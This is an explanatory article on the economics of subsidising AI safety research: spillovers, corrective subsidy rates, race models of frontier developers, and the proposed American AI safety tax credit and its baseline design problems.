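# Subsidies and tax credits for AI safety research and safeguards

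## Why AI safety work may be underfunded, and how a subsidy could correct it

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing accidents, helping people do serious harm or escaping their developers' control. It is closely related to evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and to security measures that protect a model from theft. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fund much of this work from the same budgets they use to improve their products. A subsidy uses government money to make an activity cheaper, through a grant, a prize or a lower tax bill. Many governments already subsidise ordinary research this way, and two American proposals would create a tax credit specifically for AI safety. The economic case for such a subsidy starts from the claim that a developer bears the whole cost of safety work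 but keeps only part of the benefit.

### Who gains from safety work

Economists call a benefit that goes to people who do not pay for it a positive externality, or spillover. If a developer publishes a better alignment method, meaning a way of training a model to behave as its designers intend, rivals can adopt it for the price of implementing it, and whoever paid for the original work collects nothing from them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) mentions one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers published it in 2017, and frontier systems still depend on it and its descendants.

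Evaluations benefit others in a different way. A developer might pay to test whether its new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The result would help regulators decide what rules they need, and it would be useful to other companies training similar models. For the developer, a bad result mostly means delay. Developers that do extra testing before a release risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped guide.

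Security work has spillovers even though nobody publishes anything. A model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer guards the weights because a thief would get its product for free. But the thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it against people who have never dealt with the developer, and the developer's accounts don't include those people's losses.

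Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, make the general point in terms of public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). The chips, money and specialists that go into safety research are rival and excludable, but the knowledge it produces is often neither, although secrecy or a patent can restrict its use for a time. Each company and country can therefore wait for others to pay, so total investment ends up too low.

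*Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier developers to release small versions of their models to outside researchers, traces the argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1962 that private firms invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. Trout suspects that the shortfall is worst in exploratory safety research, where a firm pays a large fixed cost up front for a result that may help everyone. Arrow's reasoning applies equally to research into faster chips and more capable models, so on its own it supports subsidising research in general. Subsidising safety in particular requires a further claim, either that safety research has larger spillovers than other research or that it reduces a harm that developers do not pay for.

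### How large the subsidy should be

A firm keeps spending on safety as long as the next dollar returns at least a dollar to the firm. Write *x* for its spending, *B(x)* for the value of the work to the firm and *E(x)* for its value to everyone else. The firm stops where its own marginal benefit, the gain from one more dollar, equals the cost of that dollar:

*B′(x)* = 1

Society would do better if the firm went on until the marginal benefit to everyone equalled the cost:

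*B′(x)* + *E′(x)* = 1

A subsidy that covers a share *s* of each dollar lowers the firm's own cost to 1 − *s*, so the firm spends until *B′(x)* = 1 − *s*. It spends the socially best amount when *s* equals *E′(x)*, the marginal benefit to others, measured at that level of spending. Economists call this a corrective subsidy.

In a hypothetical example, the first dollar a developer spends on safety work is worth $1.50 to it, and that value falls by 5 cents with each further million dollars spent. Without a subsidy, the developer stops at $10 million, where the last dollar returns one dollar. Two different projects could have this same private return. One stops a customer-service chatbot from inventing refund policies, and nearly all the benefit stays with the developer and its paying customers. The other produces an alignment method that the developer publishes.

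| | Chatbot fix | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to others per extra dollar | 5 cents | 30 cents |
| Spending without a subsidy | $10 million | $10 million |
| Best spending for society | $11 million | $16 million |
| Ideal subsidy rate | 5% | 30% |
| Spending under a flat 30% subsidy | $16 million | $16 million |

A flat 30 percent rate is right for the published method but far too high for the chatbot fix. When spending on the chatbot fix reaches $16 million, the last dollar brings 70 cents to the developer and 5 cents to others, a total benefit of only 75 cents. Over the $5 million of excess spending, the waste comes to $625,000. A single rate also gives the developer no reason to publish. Publishing helps rivals, so it probably lowers the developer's return, and a government that wants shared results would have to pay more for them than for results the developer keeps private.

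The derivation also leaves out the cost of raising public money. Under the published method, the treasury pays 30 percent of $16 million in research spending, or $4.8 million, although the first $10 million of research would have happened anyway. The extra research brings a net gain of $900,000. If each dollar of tax also costs the economy 20 cents in discouraged work and investment, raising the $4.8 million costs $960,000, and the policy causes a net loss. Under that assumption, the best subsidy rate falls from 30 percent to about 14 percent.

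In practice, the hard part is estimating *E′*. The example assumes a value for it, but companies don't record benefits to outsiders in their accounts. For a rare catastrophe, the estimate also depends on contested guesses about how likely the catastrophe is and how much a given piece of research would reduce the odds. Any rate a legislature sets will therefore be a rough judgement.

### Paying for safeguards and charging for risk

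Spillovers lead firms to do too little beneficial work. Developers may also create too much risk, because they do not pay for all of it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Firms have even less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

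The textbook remedy for a harm that a firm doesn't pay for is a charge equal to the damage from one more unit of the risky activity, or liability for the damage afterwards. Either gives the firm a reason to do whatever reduces the damage, including releasing a model later or never. A subsidy for safeguards is narrower. Trout uses a distinction from accident law between care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity, such as how many miles they drive. The subsidy makes care cheaper but doesn't charge for activity, and it may increase activity a little by making the whole business cheaper to run.

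Suppose each release of a new model causes an expected $100 million of harm to outsiders, and subsidised safeguards cut this to $60 million. Total harm falls unless the number of releases rises by more than two thirds, which a modest tax credit is unlikely to cause, so the subsidy helps. But outsiders still bear the remaining $60 million per release, and the credit does not reward a developer for delaying a release by six months, because the developer loses sales rather than spending money that could qualify.

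### What developers spend

Public figures on safety spending are scarce, and they come from the companies themselves. The most specific is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers report several measures, including how they divide their compute, the processing power that runs and trains models. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and that the share was 12 percent within research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads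 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic also conceded that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. Developers have no standard method for such counts, so a rival's figure might not be comparable.

The press coverage uses the word "safety" loosely. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same numbers as 6 to 12 percent of computing resources going to "safety monitoring", which suggests surveillance of running systems more than research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12 percent to be the share of research compute used by AI-driven work of every kind, which would not be a measure of safety work. Because the reports disagree about what the 12 percent measures, the 6 percent is the more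 reliable figure.

Converting the 6 percent into dollars is harder. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus for investors, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It called the returns on that spending unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six percent of that would be about $540 million. But the $8.95 billion includes running Claude for customers, and the 6 percent applies only to research, so the compute bill for safety was probably well below $540 million. Salaries would be an additional cost.

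Some expert opinion suggests that 6 percent is too little, but it does not establish the efficient level, which depends on the unmeasured *E′*. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own model of a frontier developer assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all compute, which is 9 percent of research compute once the customers' share is removed. Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. Respondents were more likely to choose "much more" when the question's examples did not include everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. Trout works for a company that insures AI and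 argues for compulsory insurance.

In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Trout describes the "superalignment" team responsible for this work as OpenAI's only team dedicated to the safety and controllability of future superhuman systems. OpenAI disbanded the team before the four years were up. Neither Gan nor Trout says how much compute the team received. Even if OpenAI had delivered the full amount, it would have been a shrinking share of the company's compute as the total grew, because the pledge covered only a fifth of the 2023 stock. If a developer's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is 2.5 percent of the stock three years later. Outsiders would also have struggled to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because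 Gan notes that enforcing any such allocation requires seeing how a developer uses its compute, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

### Why firms pay for some safety anyway

Developers do have private reasons to invest in safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025), which would make safety a selling point. Trout agrees that the market rewards preventing ordinary product failures. A firm that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition already encourages that research. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits also give firms reason to invest. Using a theoretical model, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that companies building products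 on a shared AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. However, the company supplying the model may invest too little because it does not capture the full benefit.

This is a good argument against subsidising the chatbot fix, but a much weaker one against subsidising work to prevent rare catastrophes. Tsoy's model deliberately leaves them out, and customers cannot easily reward a developer for lowering the odds of something that has never happened. Liability may not supply that incentive either, since harm can be hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users. Anthropic's conduct suggests that competition limits how far a developer will act on good intentions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of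 the industry joins in.

### The tax terms

Much of the debate concerns tax credits, and five terms recur.

- A tax credit is an amount subtracted from the tax that a firm owes. A 20 percent credit on $5 million of eligible safety work cuts the bill by $1 million.
- A deduction is an amount subtracted from taxable income, so it is worth only the tax rate times the amount. At the American federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a $1 million deduction saves $210,000.
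- Refundability means that the government pays out in cash whatever part of a credit exceeds the tax owed. A firm with no tax due receives $1 million from a refundable credit of that size and nothing that year from a non-refundable one.
- Additionality is the extent to which a subsidy causes work that would not have happened without it. In the example of the published method, $6 million of the $16 million is additional.
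- Relabelling is reporting ordinary spending under a subsidised heading without changing the work. A developer that books routine bug-fixing as "robustness research" collects the credit and does nothing new.

Capability research is unusually easy to relabel as AI safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that a firm can separate fairly cleanly from capability research, such as incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. They also list work that a firm cannot separate as cleanly, including technical alignment research and reliability improvements, and they warn of "safety-washing", in which companies describe capability advances in the language of safety. Anthropic counted evenly mixed work as capability research, which made its safety share look smaller. A company claiming a tax credit for safety research would have a strong incentive to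 count the same work as safety.

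## What economic models predict when safety is subsidised

A corrective subsidy is easiest to calculate for a developer without rivals. Real developers race each other, so a payment for safety may also change how fast they go and how their competitors respond. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically. They assume how companies behave and work out what would follow. When a result depends on numbers, they mostly use ones that nobody has measured. Their models are not empirical evidence, but they are useful for finding out what would have to be true for a subsidy to work.

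### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, leaves the race out. A single decision-maker, standing for all Americans alive today, divides income between consumption and efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The decision-maker keeps spending until a further dollar buys only a dollar's worth of survival. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the condition is

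*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend a little under 2 percent of GDP.

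Jones's full model gives much larger answers. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the answer ranges from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if he also counts the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one. Even 1 percent of GDP is about $850 per American per year, or nearly $300 billion in total, which is far more than Anthropic spends on compute for safety research.

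Most of the increase from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending. The rough calculation uses 0.01, while the curve Jones chooses for the full model implies 0.275 at the baseline optimum. He has no data on AI risk for either figure. As spending becomes more effective, the best share of GDP rises and then falls. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent in the baseline, and 12.5 percent if a year's GDP would remove 80 percent, because less spending is then needed.

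Below some level of effectiveness, the best amount is nothing at all. Jones derives the approximate condition for this:

*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs, but zero in 33.1 percent.

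The argument for a very large safety budget depends on whether spending more would make AI safer, which Jones's model can't establish. Jones doesn't specify who should spend the money or on what, although he ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He also takes the development of AI as given, so his model can't be used to compare a dollar of safety research with a month of delay.

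### When cheaper compute makes a race more dangerous

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the rivals back in. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance of all the racers. The winner collects a prize of fixed size unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody collects anything and every developer bears a cost. Two equations describe what compute buys:

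*p* = *B* · *Xₚ*^*β*

*s* = *A* · *Xₛ*^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*)

*Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the compute the developer uses for performance and for safety, and *p* is the resulting performance. *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The important parameter is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, with *θ* = 0 meaning that it becomes no harder.

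If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, substituting the first equation into the second shows that the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* = *β* = 0.5, the odds improve by about 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5. They worsen by about 16 percent if *θ* is 1.5, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute therefore raises safety if, and only if, *θ* > *α*/*β*. A general subsidy for compute makes disaster more likely under the same condition.

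Nobody knows the value of *θ*. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how performance grows with compute far more than how safety does. To illustrate how safety might keep up, they cite one 2022 result that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger, but this is weak evidence about systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

To model a subsidy for only one developer, Jensen and colleagues hold its rival's price of compute constant and gradually lower the price it pays. Unless *θ* is low, safety falls at first, because the favoured developer still has a serious competitor to beat and buys more performance, which makes its own system harder to control. As its price approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent. By then the other developer can't realistically win, so the favoured one can put its nearly free compute into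 safety instead of performance.

That recovery requires a fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues concede that the result is not strictly true if better performance is worth having even without a competitor. For a company with a product to sell, it surely is. A government that acted on the result would also be choosing which company gets a monopoly.

With a smaller budget, it is hard to know whom to help. Suppose one developer is twice as productive at improving performance, and the government can halve one developer's compute price. When *θ* is high, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, but helping neither is safer still. Subsidising the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if its rival is far more complacent about the difficulty of safety and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If "careful" instead means that a developer has more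 to lose from a disaster, helping the less careful one is often better, because the subsidy relieves some of its pressure to cut corners, while the careful rival will cut few anyway. Jensen and colleagues checked all these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them.

The model concerns a discount on compute for any purpose. A tax credit for safety would lower only the price of *Xₛ*. Jensen and colleagues don't solve that case, so their results are not a direct argument against such a credit. But if a developer relabels capability research as safety, the credit becomes a general discount on compute, and the warning about *θ* applies in full.

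### Safer developers may race faster

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how quickly to advance by setting a constant share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future profits of all three. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by 2.5.

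Delay is useful because it gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, although it also means more months of exposure at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. A racing developer accepts the extra month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The formula multiplies them because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard it creates for everyone. The other term is the reward for getting ahead, where *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent a month, or about 8.3 percent together. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer,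 slowing down doesn't change anyone's position, and the developers jointly count the whole hazard. They would then accept another month of delay if *V* were only 0.25 percent.

More safety work lowers *V*, because it leaves less hazard for a delay to remove, but it doesn't change the right-hand side of that inequality, so the developers speed up. Gan measures this by imposing higher safety shares on all three.

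| Safety share | Research share in a race | Catastrophe risk in a race | Catastrophe risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Racing cancels less than half of the benefit of safety work, although the bottom row might suggest more. Gan's equations imply that if the developers had kept their research share at 50 percent, raising the safety share to 25 percent would have cut the risk to about 46 percent. Faster racing therefore cancels roughly 8 points of that 29-point improvement. Gan reports a similar loss, 26 to 34 percent of the gain, when safety research becomes more productive instead of better funded. The large difference between 53.6 and 4.1 percent comes from the speed rule, which lowers the risk to 5.8 percent without any extra safety work.

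The speed rule in the table is also extreme. It limits capability research to 0.06 percent of compute when the safety share is 5 percent, and it lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Gan finds that if the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent, only modestly better than the 53.6 percent that racing developers reach with a 25 percent safety share. For a government able to impose a one-year delay but not a four-year one, the two policies would be much closer than the table suggests.

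All of these figures follow from scenario inputs and are not estimates. Gan takes the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets *κ* so that developers choose to race at 50 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain. The model also gives developers no reward for serving customers during the race, so at a 25 percent safety share they put all their remaining compute into research. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, so the model probably overstates how much faster developers would race. Gan also imposes the safety share directly, so the results don't show how large a tax credit would be needed to produce it.

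Gan's earlier paper on allocating compute compares taking the compute for extra safety work from customers with taking it from capability research, and finds that progress at the frontier slows if it comes from research. A credit restricted to compute that a developer had moved out of capability research would therefore have some of the effect of a speed limit, though an auditor would have to establish what the developer would otherwise have done.

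Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speed as before. Audits can still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, within the limits shown in the table, but Gan doesn't model how well they work. A pledge by one developer to slow down wouldn't achieve much. If only one of the three developers adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent.

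### Paying the model's provider or its customers

Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. A single provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

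*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

In this equation, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how expensive accidents are. The firm's own safety work is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general safety data suit any particular business less well than the firm's own. *β* measures how quickly additional safety work reduces accidents.

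Each firm has a target for total safety and supplies whatever the provider does not. If the target is 100 units and the provider contributes 40, the firm adds 60. If a subsidy persuades the provider to contribute 55, the firm cuts its own work to 45 and the chatbot is as safe as before. The subsidy saves every firm 15 units of duplicated effort, but it adds no safety until the provider's contribution passes 100. While the firms are still doing some safety work, subsidising them instead improves safety, because it raises their target. Once they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

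Firms generally aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot reduces a firm's costs and lets it take sales from competitors, which is no gain for the industry as a whole. When Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from the products, firms aim for too much safety only if competition is strong. For products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, that requires at least eight competing firms. This broader measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

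The provider can't charge for the full value of its safety work. Under a subscription fee, it receives a share of each firm's gain equal to its bargaining power, so an even split gives it 50 cents for each dollar of benefit to its customers. With fees per token (the small chunks of text that a model processes), it keeps even less. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates separately and nobody arranges a joint payment. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the industry.

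This complicates the earlier example of the chatbot fix, which looked like a poor use of public money because the developer and its customers kept nearly all the benefit. If the developer receives only half of that benefit, it may still do too little. But better contracts could solve this as well as a subsidy could, and in either case Tsoy assumes that firms pay for the accidents they cause. That assumption fails if a catastrophe kills outsiders or bankrupts the firm.

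### Rewards, penalties and unknown risk

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of influencing a race to develop a technology. In its model, teams compete over many rounds, and each either takes safety precautions, which are costly and slow, or skips them. When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams choose to be safe without any encouragement if the probability of disaster is above about 78 percent. Below about 33 percent, they skip precautions and are better off for it on average. Between those levels, they would all do better with precautions, but competition leads them not to take any.

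The incentives come from the other teams, which can reward a safe competitor by helping it go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge, or punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities. Doing either also slows the team that does it. In the middle range, penalties usually reduce unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do. But effective penalties can also discourage risk-taking when the danger is low and, in the model, skipping precautions is worthwhile. Rewards don't have that drawback, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

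That advice depends heavily on who a disaster harms. In their model, the reckless team loses its own winnings and nobody else is harmed. If outsiders were harmed too, skipping precautions would be worthwhile in fewer cases, and the harm from too little regulation would grow relative to the harm from too much. The reward is also extra speed, which is itself a source of danger in Gan's model.

### Why the models disagree

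Jones and Tsoy give the most support to paying for safety, and Han and colleagues favour rewards when the risk is unknown. Gan's results support a limit on speed. Jensen and colleagues' results are closer to Gan's if safety gets much harder as performance improves, because raising the price of compute then makes the race safer.

The disagreement comes mostly from what each model lets companies do. Jones's decision-maker has no rivals and can't choose a speed, so spending on safety can't provoke a faster race. Tsoy's firms have rivals, but being safer helps them win customers. Gan's developers win by arriving first, and a safety budget doesn't make arriving first less valuable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about two firms that choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Faster safety progress makes it easier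 for the firms to sustain a slow pace, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, there is still an equilibrium in which both race.

Tsoy's assumptions seem closer to the truth for ordinary product failures, but the racing models are more relevant to catastrophes. Their predictions depend on whether safety becomes harder faster than safety research improves, and on how much developers speed up when their systems become safer. Nobody has measured either. Even in Gan's model, which gives the strongest support for a speed limit, safety work cuts the risk by 21 points, and combining it with the common rule gives the lowest risk. Jensen and colleagues raise the more serious problem for a tax credit, which is that the subsidy may leave everyone less safe than no subsidy would if developers can spend safety money on performance. The definition of eligible work could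 therefore matter more than the rate.

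## Two American proposals for an AI safety tax credit

Two American proposals would give tax credits for AI safety work, so each needs a definition of that work that a tax inspector can apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology advocacy group, put a two-page plan to Congress in March 2025. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, have designed a broader scheme that would also subsidise customers and take money back from developers whose systems fail.

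### ARI's plan

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development, alongside the existing US research credit. The new credit would cover eight areas: protection against attacks and intrusion, robustness and fail-safe mechanisms, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, bias and fairness, and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run it and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would expire after ten years, partly to make Congress review whether it had worked.

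To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on these areas than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages risk.

The publication condition gives developers a reason to share what they learn, but it also makes the credit less attractive. On a $4 million project the credit is worth $1 million, so a developer that expected to lose more than that by informing its rivals would keep the results to itself. Developers could also publish but leave out the useful details. ARI lets the agencies decide what counts as an adequate publication.

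The largest developers would have to do very little to meet the policy condition. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such policies. Haykel would require each policy to state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. But a developer qualifies by having a policy and keeping it up to date, and neither text makes the credit depend on whether the developer follows the policy.

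Haykel's main evidence of neglect comes from OpenAI. Besides the disbanded superalignment team, he cites reports that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety evaluations in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. According to the reports, an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's limits on harmful persuasion. It isn't clear that a tax credit would have helped, since it wouldn't have paid OpenAI for launching later.

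### What happened in Congress

Axios reported that ARI wanted Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI rules at the time, to put the credit in that year's budget package. A budget bill was also a practical choice. As Faivre and Cen explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress can pass tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

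There is no sign that the July 2025 budget law included the credit, or that Congress has taken it up since. The nearest evidence is indirect, because it concerns tax incentives for AI security audits, and ARI's credit doesn't require an audit. According to the notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a law* (2025), no such incentive had got beyond the proposal stage in either country by September 2025, although some members of Congress had shown interest in tax breaks for cybersecurity in general.

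By 2026 the debate had largely turned to taxing AI companies. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, survey the main options before Congress, including taxes on automation, on the tokens that models process and on data centres' electricity, and a tax that AI companies would pay in their own stock. They don't list a credit for safety research, though they say their survey is not exhaustive.

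Wamhoff and his co-authors also write that the 2025 law permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The total deduction stays the same, but companies get it sooner, which makes equipment cheaper to finance, whatever they use it for. For AI developers, this works as a small general subsidy for compute, a kind of subsidy that Jensen and colleagues found can raise the risk of disaster.

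### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the plan with a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Twenty-five percent of that spending is $10 million. Haykel calls this amount both a credit and the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, although a tax credit is different from an exemption.

At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, Matrix owes $210 million before any relief. A $10 million credit reduces the bill to $200 million. If the law instead exempts $10 million of income, Matrix pays 21 percent of $990 million, or $207.9 million. It saves only $2.1 million, which is 5.25 percent of what it spent on safety. ARI's memo consistently describes a credit, so the exemption is probably a slip, but a bill that copied Haykel's wording would cut the intended subsidy by almost four fifths. Haykel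 also suggests a credit that loss-making developers could receive in cash or sell.

Even the full $10 million might buy less research than it seems to. Experienced safety researchers are scarce and a tax credit can't quickly increase their number, so developers might compete for the same people by raising pay. The existing research credit has no limit on salaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?*. If a safety credit followed the same rule, a researcher's $4 million salary would bring the employer $1 million even if it hired no one new.

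### The problem with last year's baseline

ARI would require spending to exceed the previous year's so that the credit pays for new work. But the memo is unclear about whether the 25 percent credit applies to all of a developer's qualifying spending or only to the increase. Haykel's example suggests all of the spending counts, because he applies the rate to the whole $40 million without saying what Matrix spent the year before.

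On that reading, the credit contains what economists call a notch, where a tiny change in spending brings a large jump in benefit. Suppose Matrix spent $40 million last year. It would get nothing for spending $40 million again, but $10 million for spending one dollar more. A developer that had planned to spend $39 million could get the full $10 million by relabeling a little over $1 million of ordinary engineering as safety research.

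The table compares three ways of calculating a 25 percent credit over four years. Each developer spent $40 million in the year before the credit began.

| Spending over four years ($ million) | Total | Credit on all spending, if above last year's | Credit on the increase over last year | Credit on spending above a fixed $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 30, 50, 30 | 160 | 25 | 7.5 | 5 |
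| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 44, 48, 52, 56 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 10 |

ARI's plan, as it appears to read, would pay $25 million to a developer that alternates high and low years of spending, even though it does no more work than one that spends steadily. To create this pattern, the developer might only need to move invoices or project start dates across the end of the tax year. A developer that grows gradually would receive $50 million for doing $40 million more work than the steady one, even if it would have grown without the credit.

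Paying only for the increase over last year removes the notch and costs much less. But it doesn't stop developers from alternating, and any extra spending also raises the baseline for the following year. A developer that raises its annual spending from $40 million to $50 million and keeps it there does $40 million of additional work over four years and gets $2.5 million, an effective rate of about 6 percent.

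With a fixed base, both developers that do $40 million of extra work receive $10 million, which matches the law's 25 percent rate. Alternating still pays a little, although Congress could prevent that by comparing four-year totals. The larger weakness is that a fixed base goes out of date. An AI company whose budgets double every year would soon claim the credit on nearly all its qualifying spending.

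Fast growth also weakens ARI's version, because its baseline is in dollars. Suppose a developer's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while the share for safety falls from 6 to 5 percent. Safety spending rises from $60 million to $100 million, so the developer would receive $25 million even though it shifted its priorities towards capabilities. A baseline set as a share of the research budget would avoid this if the IRS could measure the whole budget.

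### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's framework

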